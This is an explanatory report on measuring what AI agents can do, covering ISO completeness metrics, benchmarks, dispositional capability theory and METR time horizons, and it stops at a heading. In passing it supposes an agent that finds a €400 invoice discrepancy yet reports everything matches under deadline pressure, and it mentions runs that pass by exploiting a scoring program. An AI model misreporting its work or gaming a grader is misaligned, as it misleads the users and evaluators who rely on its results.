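# Measuring and Communicating What General-Purpose Software Agents Can Do

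## Why a feature list does not describe a general-purpose agent

A general-purpose software agent is a program that takes a goal in ordinary language and works towards it in many steps, such as reading files, running code, sending messages or operating other programs. It is built around a language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. People use such agents to fix bugs, book travel, write reports and keep accounts. Buyers, developers and regulators want to know what a given agent can do. For other programs, the software industry has long answered this question by listing the functions a program should have and counting how many it has. The share of specified functions that a program provides is called its feature completeness, or functional completeness in quality standards, but this measure works badly for agents.

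### Counting functions

The current definition of functional completeness is in ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for describing software quality. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) issued the second edition in November 2023, and India adopted the text word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS 16443 : 2024* (2024). Functional completeness means that a product can offer enough functions for "all the specified tasks" and for everything its intended users want to achieve. Two related qualities are functional correctness, which means that the results are accurate, and functional appropriateness, which means that the functions help people finish the task without needless steps. All three belong to a broader quality, functional suitability, which the standard defines only for use "under specified conditions".

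The arithmetic is in a companion standard on measurement, ISO/IEC 25023, for which ISO (2026) has circulated a new draft. If B is the number of functions specified and A is the number missing, then

X = 1 − A/B

For example, an accounting package's specification might list 50 functions, such as importing a bank statement, matching an invoice to a purchase order, and exporting a tax report. If the developers have built 46, four are missing, so X = 1 − 4/50 = 0.92, and the package is 92% complete. Functional correctness uses the same formula, with incorrect functions in place of missing ones. If 2 of the 46 compute a wrong total, correctness is 1 − 2/46, or about 0.96.

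Testers then tie the list to evidence. Under the syllabus for ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), a qualification from an international software testing board, they link each test case to the requirement it checks. This shows which requirements have a test and is called requirements coverage. Acceptance tests, ideally run by the intended users, check whether the product meets their business needs.

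A buyer who reads "92% complete, every requirement tested, accepted by users" learns a good deal only if two assumptions hold. The first is that someone can list the functions in advance; otherwise B is undefined. The second is that a function that passes its test works for every user under the stated conditions; otherwise "present" means different things for different users.

Neither assumption was ever quite true. ISO concedes in the measurement draft that it is very difficult to specify stakeholders' needs completely at the start of a project, and advises measuring repeatedly as the requirements change. ISTQB warns of an "absence-of-defects fallacy": a team can test every specified requirement, fix every defect it finds, and still deliver something that does not meet its users' needs. A passed test also proves little by itself, because exhaustive testing is impossible except in trivial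 cases and some defects cause a failure only in specific circumstances. For example, an invoice-matching function might pass every test in euros but fail on an invoice in yen, which has no cents. The count also does not reflect the importance of each function. It is 92% whether the four missing functions are colour themes or include the posting of payments.

Engineers could tolerate this because they could fix the errors. Once somebody found the yen bug, a developer fixed it and added a test to catch it if it returned. After that, the same input mostly gave the same answer until somebody changed the code. Such fixes tended to narrow the gap between the feature list and the product.

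AI systems have their own quality standard, ISO/IEC 25059, and a second edition is in draft to replace the one from 2023. The draft, which appears in Europe as CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, includes a note on functional correctness saying that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". It adopts functional completeness unchanged. The draft therefore allows for functions that work only some of the time, but it still assumes that the functions can be listed. This is reasonable for a system that sorts images, which has one function with an error rate. ISO's measurement draft covers that case with functional accuracy, which is 0.9 if the system misclassifies 10 images out of 100. For a general-purpose agent, listing the functions is already a problem.

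### A model and a harness

"An agent is a model plus a harness", in the formula of *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents. The model is the trained neural network alone. The harness, which some developers call a scaffold, is the software around it. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions for the name. There must be a loop in which reasoning, action and observation alternate; an interface to tools; some management of what enters and leaves the text the model works from; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend on the model's obedience. In the product Claude Code, for instance, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness. (An evaluation harness, the software that runs and grades tests, is a separate thing with an unfortunate name.)

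In the simplest version, the harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either a tool name and its inputs or a final answer. If the reply names a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit on steps or money.

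In a conventional accounting package, a developer fixes the order of steps in advance: purchase order, approval, matching, payment. An agent works out the order at run time from the goal the user states, so different goals can lead to different sequences. The number B in the completeness formula would therefore have to count the goals that people might state.

Counting tools does not show what an agent can do either. For *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) at Mercor, a company that builds tests for AI systems, worked with the finance-software company Ramp to set nine models 160 bookkeeping tasks. Each model had 91 tools for handling files, spreadsheets, mail, code and accounting records. If tools count as functions, every agent was 100% complete. Yet for 93 of the 160 tasks, no model succeeded on any attempt. Benchek and colleagues also classified 74 poor runs by the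 three best models, and none of the failures involved tool use. A tool count is also misleading because one of the tools executes code, so it alone can perform as many functions as there are programs to write.

*Living Software* (Cheng, 2026), an essay in the online publication Every, describes the difference from a user's perspective. It separates "tool-like" software, which has a purpose and should stay as it is, from "living" software, whose users find purposes that its makers did not fully anticipate. The essay is one writer's account of using an agent and is not based on measurements. Cheng writes, "I don't want my hammer to work only 92 percent of the time". The accounting package is also 92% complete, but its buyer can rely on 46 functions and knows which four are missing, while someone using that hammer can't tell which blows will miss.

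### Benchmarks and success rates

Without a list of functions to check, testers have to give the agent tasks and see how it does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a success rate is the share of attempts that succeed under that rule. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, calls each attempt a trial and distinguishes the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end of the trial, from the agent's own account of it. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Anthropic also points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

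A success rate resembles functional completeness because both are fractions, but its denominator is a sample of tasks that somebody chose rather than a specification that the buyer can read. A success rate of 92% describes performance on those tasks under the conditions tested. It is at best a sample of the system's capability, meaning what the system would do across a stated range of conditions.

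### One month of invoices

Suppose a small company's bookkeeper asks an agent to reconcile last month's supplier invoices and report what doesn't match. The agent has to find the invoices, purchase orders, records of goods received and bank statement, match them up, and explain whatever is left over. Whether it succeeds depends on at least five things.

The most obvious is the task itself. "Reconcile the invoices" could mean ten tidy invoices from two suppliers, or three hundred in four currencies with a disputed delivery among them. *FinBalance* (2026) tests whether a model can turn a bundle of invoices, bank statements and contracts into a balance sheet, and the best score for getting the final sheet exactly right was 46%. In APEX-Accounting, the strongest model overall, Claude Fable 5, met 59.4% of the graders' criteria on reconciliation tasks and 51.0% on tasks that involved building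 schedules and accruals. Both APEX-Accounting figures are low partly because Benchek and colleagues selected material on which three leading models had scored badly, so they don't estimate how an agent would do on an average firm's books. Sometimes the difficulty is that the documents leave something out. One task in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) asks for a system that flags suspicious supplier invoices but never states the rule for flagging them, so the agent has to get the rule by questioning the customer. The bookkeeper's "doesn't match" is unclear in the same way, because it could mean any difference or only one worth a phone call.

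The wording of a request may also affect whether an agent succeeds, or it may affect only the cost of the run. "Last month's invoices" may mean those dated last month or those that arrived last month, and an agent that picks the wrong reading will process the wrong invoices, however carefully it works. Benchmark tasks can be ambiguous too. Anthropic describes some that asked for a script without naming a file path, while the tests looked for it in a particular place, so an agent could fail through no fault of its own. Even a paraphrase that keeps the meaning can change what an agent does. In a pilot for *Read and Ignore* (2026), which observed agents that had no assigned goal, one model wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, in none under one paraphrase and in all of them under another. Each version had only ten runs, so the exact percentages deserve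 little weight. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), by contrast, an instruction to develop several approaches and compare them multiplied the models' reasoning text by between 2.4 and 7.4, but success barely changed, from 96.5% to 95.2%. The tasks were too easy for success to rise much, though it could have fallen much further.

What an agent can do also depends on the tools and data available to it. The bookkeeper's invoices may be rows in a database or photographs of crumpled paper. The test set of *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) has 1,980 invoice-reconciliation cases, half with images and half with text only, and these are two different jobs for a model that cannot process images. An agent may also fail to open a document it has access to. In one run published by Benchek and colleagues, an agent made 41 tool calls and confirmed that the ledgers agreed, but never opened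 the addendum that settled how to treat certain legal fees. It missed a misclassified $23,500, the error around which the experts had built the task. A tool's description can affect whether the model calls it. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the small model Phi-4 called the same tool in 45% of episodes under one description and in 92% under another. The budget matters too. Claude Fable 5 went from meeting 11.8% of criteria to 55.2% as its budget rose from $1 to $50 a task, whereas a change of harness moved the average model by only 1.2 points.

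Data can also change while the agent is working. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 24 tasks, including one that involved matching invoices against orders and goods receipts. In one version of each task, the agent had the final facts from the start. In the other, it began with an outdated fact, such as a wrong goods receipt, and got the correction partway through. In 52 of the 360 pairs of model and task, the agent succeeded in the first version but failed in the second, while in 20 it failed in the first but succeeded in the second.

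Those 20 are odd. A correction might help by drawing attention to the figure that matters, but each model attempted each version only once, and some of the changes in both directions would probably have occurred without any correction. A language model usually produces text by drawing each next piece from a probability distribution, so two runs of the same request can diverge early and end with different results. Benchek and colleagues measured this variation with eight attempts per task. The most that any model solved at least once was 21.5% of tasks, and the most that any model solved on all eight attempts was 2.6%, or roughly 34 and 4 of the 160 tasks. The bookkeeper needs the job done every month. Even if a much better agent had a 90% chance of getting each month right, and the months were independent, the chance of a whole year without a failure would be 0.9 to the twelfth power, or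 about 28%.

Finally, the agent that reconciles the books in March may be a different agent by September, because developers replace the model, rewrite the harness and add tools, often without the user doing anything. Cheng's own agent gets new releases almost daily. Some add abilities, and some of the same releases have locked Cheng out and led to a day of bug-hunting. Over longer periods, agents mostly improve, and by a lot. Anthropic reports that language models went from 40% to over 80% in a single year on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. The statement that version 4.1 of the accounting package has 46 of its 50 functions will always be true of version 4.1, but a success rate without a date, a model version and a harness version soon describes an agent that nobody can use any more. The score alone also doesn't explain why it changed. *The Anatomy of Harness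 Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), written by engineers at Google, describes developers who see a composite benchmark score shift by a few percentage points and have no idea why.

The bookkeeper still has to decide whether to hand over next month's invoices to the agent. All the available evidence will come from a limited number of earlier runs on other tasks, with other tools and files. How should that evidence be measured and reported to make it as useful for judging an agent as "46 of 50" was for judging the accounting package?

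## What it means to say that a system has a capability

The bookkeeper is asking about invoices the agent has not seen yet. Past runs record the agent's performance, but the bookkeeper wants to know about its capability, which nobody can observe directly. Philosophers have long studied the same problem in simpler cases, such as the fragility of a wine glass.

### Fragile glasses and capable agents

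A glass is fragile if it would probably break when struck hard enough, even if it never breaks. Philosophers call a property like this, which consists in what would happen under certain conditions, a disposition. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that capabilities are dispositions too. On this account, an agent can reconcile invoices if it would probably do so when asked, with a probability that depends in some regular way on measurable features of the job.

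Three requirements for describing a capability come from the philosophical literature on dispositions, such as fragility. First, dispositions come in degrees, since one glass can be more fragile than another. Second, it must make sense to compare two systems even if nobody has tested them in identical conditions. Third, something about the glass, together with the force of the blow, must cause it to break. The tester doesn't have to know what that something is. A person with a hammer and a crate of identical glasses can find the breaking force without knowing any chemistry, and a tester can find the point at which a language model starts to fail without knowing how the network works inside.

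Voudouris and colleagues write the quantity they want to measure as

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as producing a correct reconciliation, and p is its probability. The vertical bar means "given". π stands for the features of the context that affect the behaviour, such as the number of invoices and currencies, and θ stands for the relevant features of the system itself, which nobody observes directly. To measure the disposition, a tester keeps the system the same so that θ stays fixed, varies π, and estimates how p changes. The result is a curve, or a surface if several features vary at once.

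A curve shows how an agent's success rate changes with task size, which an average leaves out. Suppose an agent correctly reconciles 95% of batches of ten invoices but only 30% of batches of three hundred. It would score 82% on a test with 80 small batches and 20 large ones, but 43% on a test with 20 small and 80 large. Neither score is much use to a bookkeeper who doesn't know the mix, but a bookkeeper who has both the 95% and 30% rates can use the one for the batch size closest to their own.

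### Difficulty and incentive

Voudouris and colleagues define a capability as a disposition that varies with task demands and a propensity as one that varies with incentives. Task demands are features of the context that make a task harder, such as more invoices or a missing receipt. Incentives are features that make the system more or less inclined to behave in a certain way, such as a user's seemingly good reason for a harmful request or a hint that somebody is monitoring the conversation. If the agent finds a €400 difference but reports that everything matches because the request mentions that the manager needs clean books by five o'clock, the failure is one of propensity, and better matching skills would not fix it.

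In practice the two can be hard to separate. Telling an agent that an auditor will check the results might make it both more candid and more careful. Voudouris and colleagues accept that there may be other sensible ways to divide π, such as by the time or tools available.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities by how they affect the chance of success. In its model, more capability always helps, while a propensity can be too weak or too strong. One example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A system that is too cautious may take the certain $10, and one that is too reckless may take the 1% chance of $500. The system is likely to choose the best option only if its risk aversion falls within an "ideal band".

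Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested whether propensities help to predict results. They trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right, first using ratings of the abilities each question demands, then adding ratings of the propensities it engages. Across twelve models and six existing benchmarks of exam questions and short reasoning problems, adding the propensity ratings raised the program's AUROC on unfamiliar benchmarks by 0.019. AUROC is the probability that the program ranks a random success above a random failure, and guessing scores 0.5. On familiar benchmarks the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Both gains are small, though propensities may have little effect on how models answer exam questions. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in long tasks for agents, but they have not tested this.

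### Tea at 62.5%

Suppose a model scores 62.5% on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems. Voudouris and colleagues use an analogy to show what is wrong with treating this score as a measurement of mathematical capability. They imagine people who want to know how hot a cup of tea is but have no theory of how heat makes liquids expand. These people collect eight things that might respond to heat: five glass tubes of unknown liquids with a single mark on each, a piece of chocolate, and two people's hands. They dip each into the tea and note whether the liquid passed its mark, the chocolate melted or the hand flinched. Five of the eight respond, so they conclude that the tea's temperature is 62.5%.

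The number can be used to rank two cups, since hotter tea would set off more of the indicators. But adding two tubes with marks too high for any tea to reach would lower the same cup's score to 50%. The figure also can't be converted into one from a different kit, or extended to temperatures outside the kit's range. An average over convenient tests has the same faults. With an easier selection of tasks, the models in APEX-Accounting would have scored higher without being any better at bookkeeping.

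Voudouris and colleagues also criticise item response theory when it infers a task's difficulty only from which systems fail it. They object to red teaming as well, where testers try to provoke a system into misbehaving. A provoked failure proves that the behaviour is possible but gives little idea of how close the system is to misbehaving in ordinary use.

In place of these they propose four steps, which they illustrate with arithmetic:

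1. Define the subject. The tester states exactly which system the result will describe, for example one version of a model without a calculator.
2. Hypothesise the causes. For arithmetic, success might depend on the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how much carrying there is.
3. Put those features on a scale before testing. The tester counts steps and digits from the problem itself. If "hard" just meant "the system got it wrong", difficulty could not explain the failures.
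4. Vary the features and estimate the curve, with repeated runs at each setting.

The resulting report might give the largest number of steps at which the system still nearly always succeeds, a figure that, unlike 62.5%, has a unit.

### Succeeding when it tries

A wrong answer may mean that a system lacks the capability being tested, or that it was doing something other than the task. A right answer can also be an accident. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate both with the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in bad light but still has the skill. He could also sort every vase correctly without using that skill, if he had memorised the labels or was sorting by condition and the forgeries happened to be the battered ones.

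Language models sometimes score well on a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as counting shared words. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs.

Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at a task if it tried. The word "try" is a problem because a person who tries to add two numbers intends to add them, and it is doubtful that a neural network intends anything. They avoid this question by counting an output as an attempt at a task when aiming at that task is the best explanation of the output. A good explanation should predict what would happen if things had been different, so they suggest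 testing whether the output changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't.

Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the user had first told the model to answer 57 to every question, the answer would still be correct, but it would stay at 57 when 23 became 24, so the model would not be trying to add. A model that tries to add but consistently gets the sum wrong can still pass both checks.

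To evaluate a model, Harding and Sharadin would run many questions under several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts, and discard every output that isn't an attempt. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions. This explains why training a model to refuse harmful requests usually leaves the capability in place. The training makes the model try less often, but a well-chosen prompt can get it to try again.

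Harding and Sharadin concede that for some capabilities, such as translation, any change to the input matters to the task, so the test has nothing irrelevant to vary. The test also handles erratic models poorly. A model that answers 57 to one phrasing of an addition problem and 56 to another fails the second part of the test, so the evaluator would discard both answers as non-attempts. But the model may be unreliable at addition, in which case discarding its inconsistent mistakes would overstate its ability. Harding and Sharadin do say that behaviour is not the only possible evidence of trying, and that researchers may need to look inside the model.

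A harder case is a model trained so thoroughly that it never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but most people would say the training had removed the ability. If their account needs repair, Harding and Sharadin propose requiring that the model could actually take some action that leads to the result. They measure this by how likely the model is to produce the necessary text.

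An agent that can do the job but often doesn't try is still a bad buy for the bookkeeper. A safety tester has more reason to exclude refusals from the results, because the tester wants to know the worst that a model could do. Harding and Sharadin recommend also reporting how often a model tries, which a buyer needs to know along with the success rate.

### Which system

Choosing the subject of a capability claim takes care, because a model, the model with instructions, an agent built on it and the finished product are different systems with different capabilities, even if the vendor sells them all under one name. In the invoice example, a model alone can't open a folder, so it can't reconcile the invoices inside it. It may be able to if somebody pastes in the figures. With an added instruction never to guess, it may leave more items unresolved. In a harness with access to files, it becomes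 an agent that can find the invoices itself. The finished product may then include a filter that blocks bank details, which removes some of those abilities.

Instructions alone can greatly change the traits a model shows when tested. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave models standing instructions that pushed them towards or away from traits such as risk-taking, at seven levels. For most combinations of model and trait, the correlation between the instructed level and the measured level was 0.9 or higher. A model's risk-aversion score therefore partly reflects the instructions it was given.

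Harding and Sharadin take the model to be the trained network alone and treat everything else, even the rule for picking the next word, as background conditions. They see this as a convention. In general, they think anything testers hold fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of what is being tested, so a very elaborate harness can in effect create a new model. Voudouris and colleagues also think that no choice is universally correct, and they accept different choices provided the tester states which one was made. They compare a filtered product to a glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, and a tester who drops the box is measuring the glass and box together. It is useful to know how fragile the glass is alone as well as in the box, because a hard enough shake can still break it.

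Regulators have not settled the boundary between a model and a system either. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions of the two were often ambiguous about where one ends and the other begins. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The distinction can decide who is responsible. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It found them at fault, rather than the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to produce the material.

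### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Even a careful tester may measure the wrong property. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers claim it measures. Voudouris and colleagues make this mistake themselves. Their example of a propensity is giving honest answers under pressure, but they propose to record whether the system gives forbidden advice, which it could do honestly.

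In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps across academic benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected the 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed an existing one, and answered a fixed set of questions about each. When reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

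Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Readily available data supplied all the test items in 12.3% of the papers and some of them in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of using such items with AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score would not predict how well a model performs on larger ones. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

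These figures describe what authors wrote, and a benchmark may be valid even if nobody argued that it was. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, and it ends in 2024, so it can't show whether the makers of newer agent benchmarks do better.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. They found no such difference. Sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by another model, predicted the similarity of two benchmarks about twice as strongly as testing the same concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

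BBQ is a test of social bias. An item might state that Maria and John often go to the gym together and ask who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model could wrongly answer "John" because of prejudice or poor reasoning. When the models tested were ranked by accuracy on BBQ, the ranking was closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

This evidence is also limited because Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability, which could raise reasoning and knowledge scores together even if the two are distinct. Every task was a single question and reply, so the results may not carry over to agents. But their method can detect a clear difference between concepts, since it separated tests of refusing harmful requests from tests of refusing harmless ones.

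### A method or a programme?

To apply the dispositional account, a tester must know, or guess well, what makes a task hard. There are obvious candidates for arithmetic, but not for most of what agents do. Voudouris and colleagues admit that no mature theory exists, even of what makes mathematical problems difficult for language models. A tester could therefore follow all four steps and still vary the wrong things. For example, someone who varied only the number of ledgers might learn nothing about an agent that fails because it doesn't open an addendum.

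Voudouris and colleagues reply that early thermometry made progress despite relying on mistaken theories of heat, because researchers stated their assumptions and could revise them. They argue that evaluators should likewise propose explicit hypotheses about difficulty, test them and replace the ones that fail. They describe their approach as a "scaffold" rather than a finished methodology.

The comparison with thermometers is fair up to a point. Thermometer makers wanted to measure a single quantity, and boiling water, unlike software agents, does not change every few months. The frequent changes are perhaps the smaller problem. An agent's curve goes out of date when its developers change the agent, but processing three hundred invoices in four currencies is the same task for every agent, so a scale of task demands can remain useful after the agents measured with it have been replaced. Voudouris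 and colleagues cite one existing set of such scales with approval.

The number of relevant conditions is a bigger obstacle. If five features matter and each has four levels, there are 1,024 combinations, and running each 20 times would take 20,480 runs. With a budget of $50 a run, testing one version of one agent could cost about a million dollars. Testers need far fewer runs if they assume the curve is smooth, and Voudouris and colleagues want to use this assumption to extrapolate to tasks too dangerous to test, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. But they say that even arithmetic may show sharp thresholds, and a smooth curve fitted to easier tasks could miss one.

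A tester could use this method today for a narrow task with obvious demands, but applying it to a general-purpose agent is still a research programme. The way to judge any proposed scale of difficulty is to see whether it predicts results on tasks that were not used to build it.

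## Task suites scored by how long the work takes a person

The best-known scale of difficulty for software agents is the time a skilled person needs to do the same work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times people on a set of tasks and then measures how long the tasks can get before an agent starts to fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the resulting measure, the time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which METR predicts the agent has a 50% chance of success. The agent usually needs much less time than the expert.

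A time horizon has a unit most people understand, and its scale of difficulty doesn't depend on which AI systems pass or fail. It can also keep growing as long as METR can find longer tasks, whereas a benchmark percentage stops at 100.

### From a stopwatch to a curve

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds. Longer ones might involve training a program to classify data or debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Every task comes with written instructions and, in the suites METR used until mid-2026, a program that scores the result.

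METR gets the human times by paying professionals to do the tasks and timing them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they may search the web but may not use AI assistants on most tasks.

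METR excludes failed human attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

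To test an agent, METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness that suits it, and fixes any failures unrelated to ability. Finding the conditions under which a system performs best is called elicitation. The agent then gets six independent runs at each task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

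The last step is to fit a curve. METR assumes that the probability of success, p, depends on the human time t as follows:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR fits h and β separately for each agent, so that the curve matches the agent's passes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the formula gives p = 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of t, the curve is logistic, with the shape of a stretched S. Because the formula uses the logarithm, going from 10 to 20 minutes lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from 10 to 20 hours.

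### A worked example from 2025

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is now well behind the best models, but its results show how to use the formula. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. In *tdko's Shortform*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) posted both figures from METR's report on the model.

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The formula makes the odds of success equal to (h/t)^β, so

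(137/25)^β = 4

β = ln 4 / ln 5.48 ≈ 0.815

For a task that takes a person eight hours, or 480 minutes, the odds of success are (137/480)^0.815 ≈ 0.36, and the probability is 0.36/1.36, or about 26%. So an agent with a horizon of a little over two hours can be expected to complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks and to fail one in five 25-minute tasks.

The curve is shallow. Doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only 43%, so high reliability comes only on very short tasks. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 29 seconds, but this figure is an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks with dependable human timings, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR also found in 2026 that a fitting mistake had made all its curves slightly too shallow, so GPT-5's real 80% horizon was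 probably somewhat longer than 25 minutes.

An agent's chance of success at its 50% horizon can vary widely between tasks, rather than being even on each one. In METR's results for tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AI systems. If success depended only on how long a task takes a person, and each run were independent, all of a system's runs at a task should have ended the same way in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. A large part of an agent's success therefore depends on something about the task other than its length. A trial on the firm's own invoices is thus more informative for the bookkeeper than the horizon, because an agent that fails a job several times in a row may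 well fail it every time, even if it handles other jobs of that length easily.

### The suite of January 2026

By the end of 2025, the best agents were succeeding at most of METR's tasks. In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

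METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models again. These are some of the results in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
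| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. METR had also moved to new testing software, but it attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the different tasks and to chance. The new estimates generally fall inside the old intervals, but this is partly because those intervals are wide, so it is weaker evidence that the measure is stable.

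The estimated speed of progress also rose. Because the older models' horizons went down and the newer ones' went up, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties because they were selected without a strict rule.

The suite also had an upper limit on the horizons it could measure reliably. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and had estimates for the rest, and no task was longer than 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues explain that to locate a 50% horizon, a tester needs many tasks of about that length on which the agent succeeds about half the time. When an agent passes nearly everything, the tester has to guess the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version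 of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

### The update of November 2026

METR published a new round of tests with harder tasks on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence on public models that bears on whether AI is speeding up AI research. They also warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

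The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original, as well as tasks that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports estimates that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

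If the one-week figure is a 50% horizon, like METR's earlier headline figures, the model has even odds of completing tasks that take a person about 40 hours. That is roughly 11 times GPT-5's horizon on the January suite, although the two suites contain different tasks. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, would multiply horizons by ten each year. This estimate shows that horizons kept growing exponentially after the old suite became too easy to measure them. It falls between METR's earlier estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so by itself it doesn't show that progress has sped up or slowed down.

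METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement, with much less impressive results. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised by the results and called for much more work of this kind.

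Two tests are a small sample, and "useful" is a demanding standard that some human designs would presumably also miss. But the results fit what researchers know about training. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This works best when a program can check the answer. METR's earlier suites consisted of tasks that a program can check, so they sampled the kind of work that developers can most easily train models to do.

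### How much depends on the analysis

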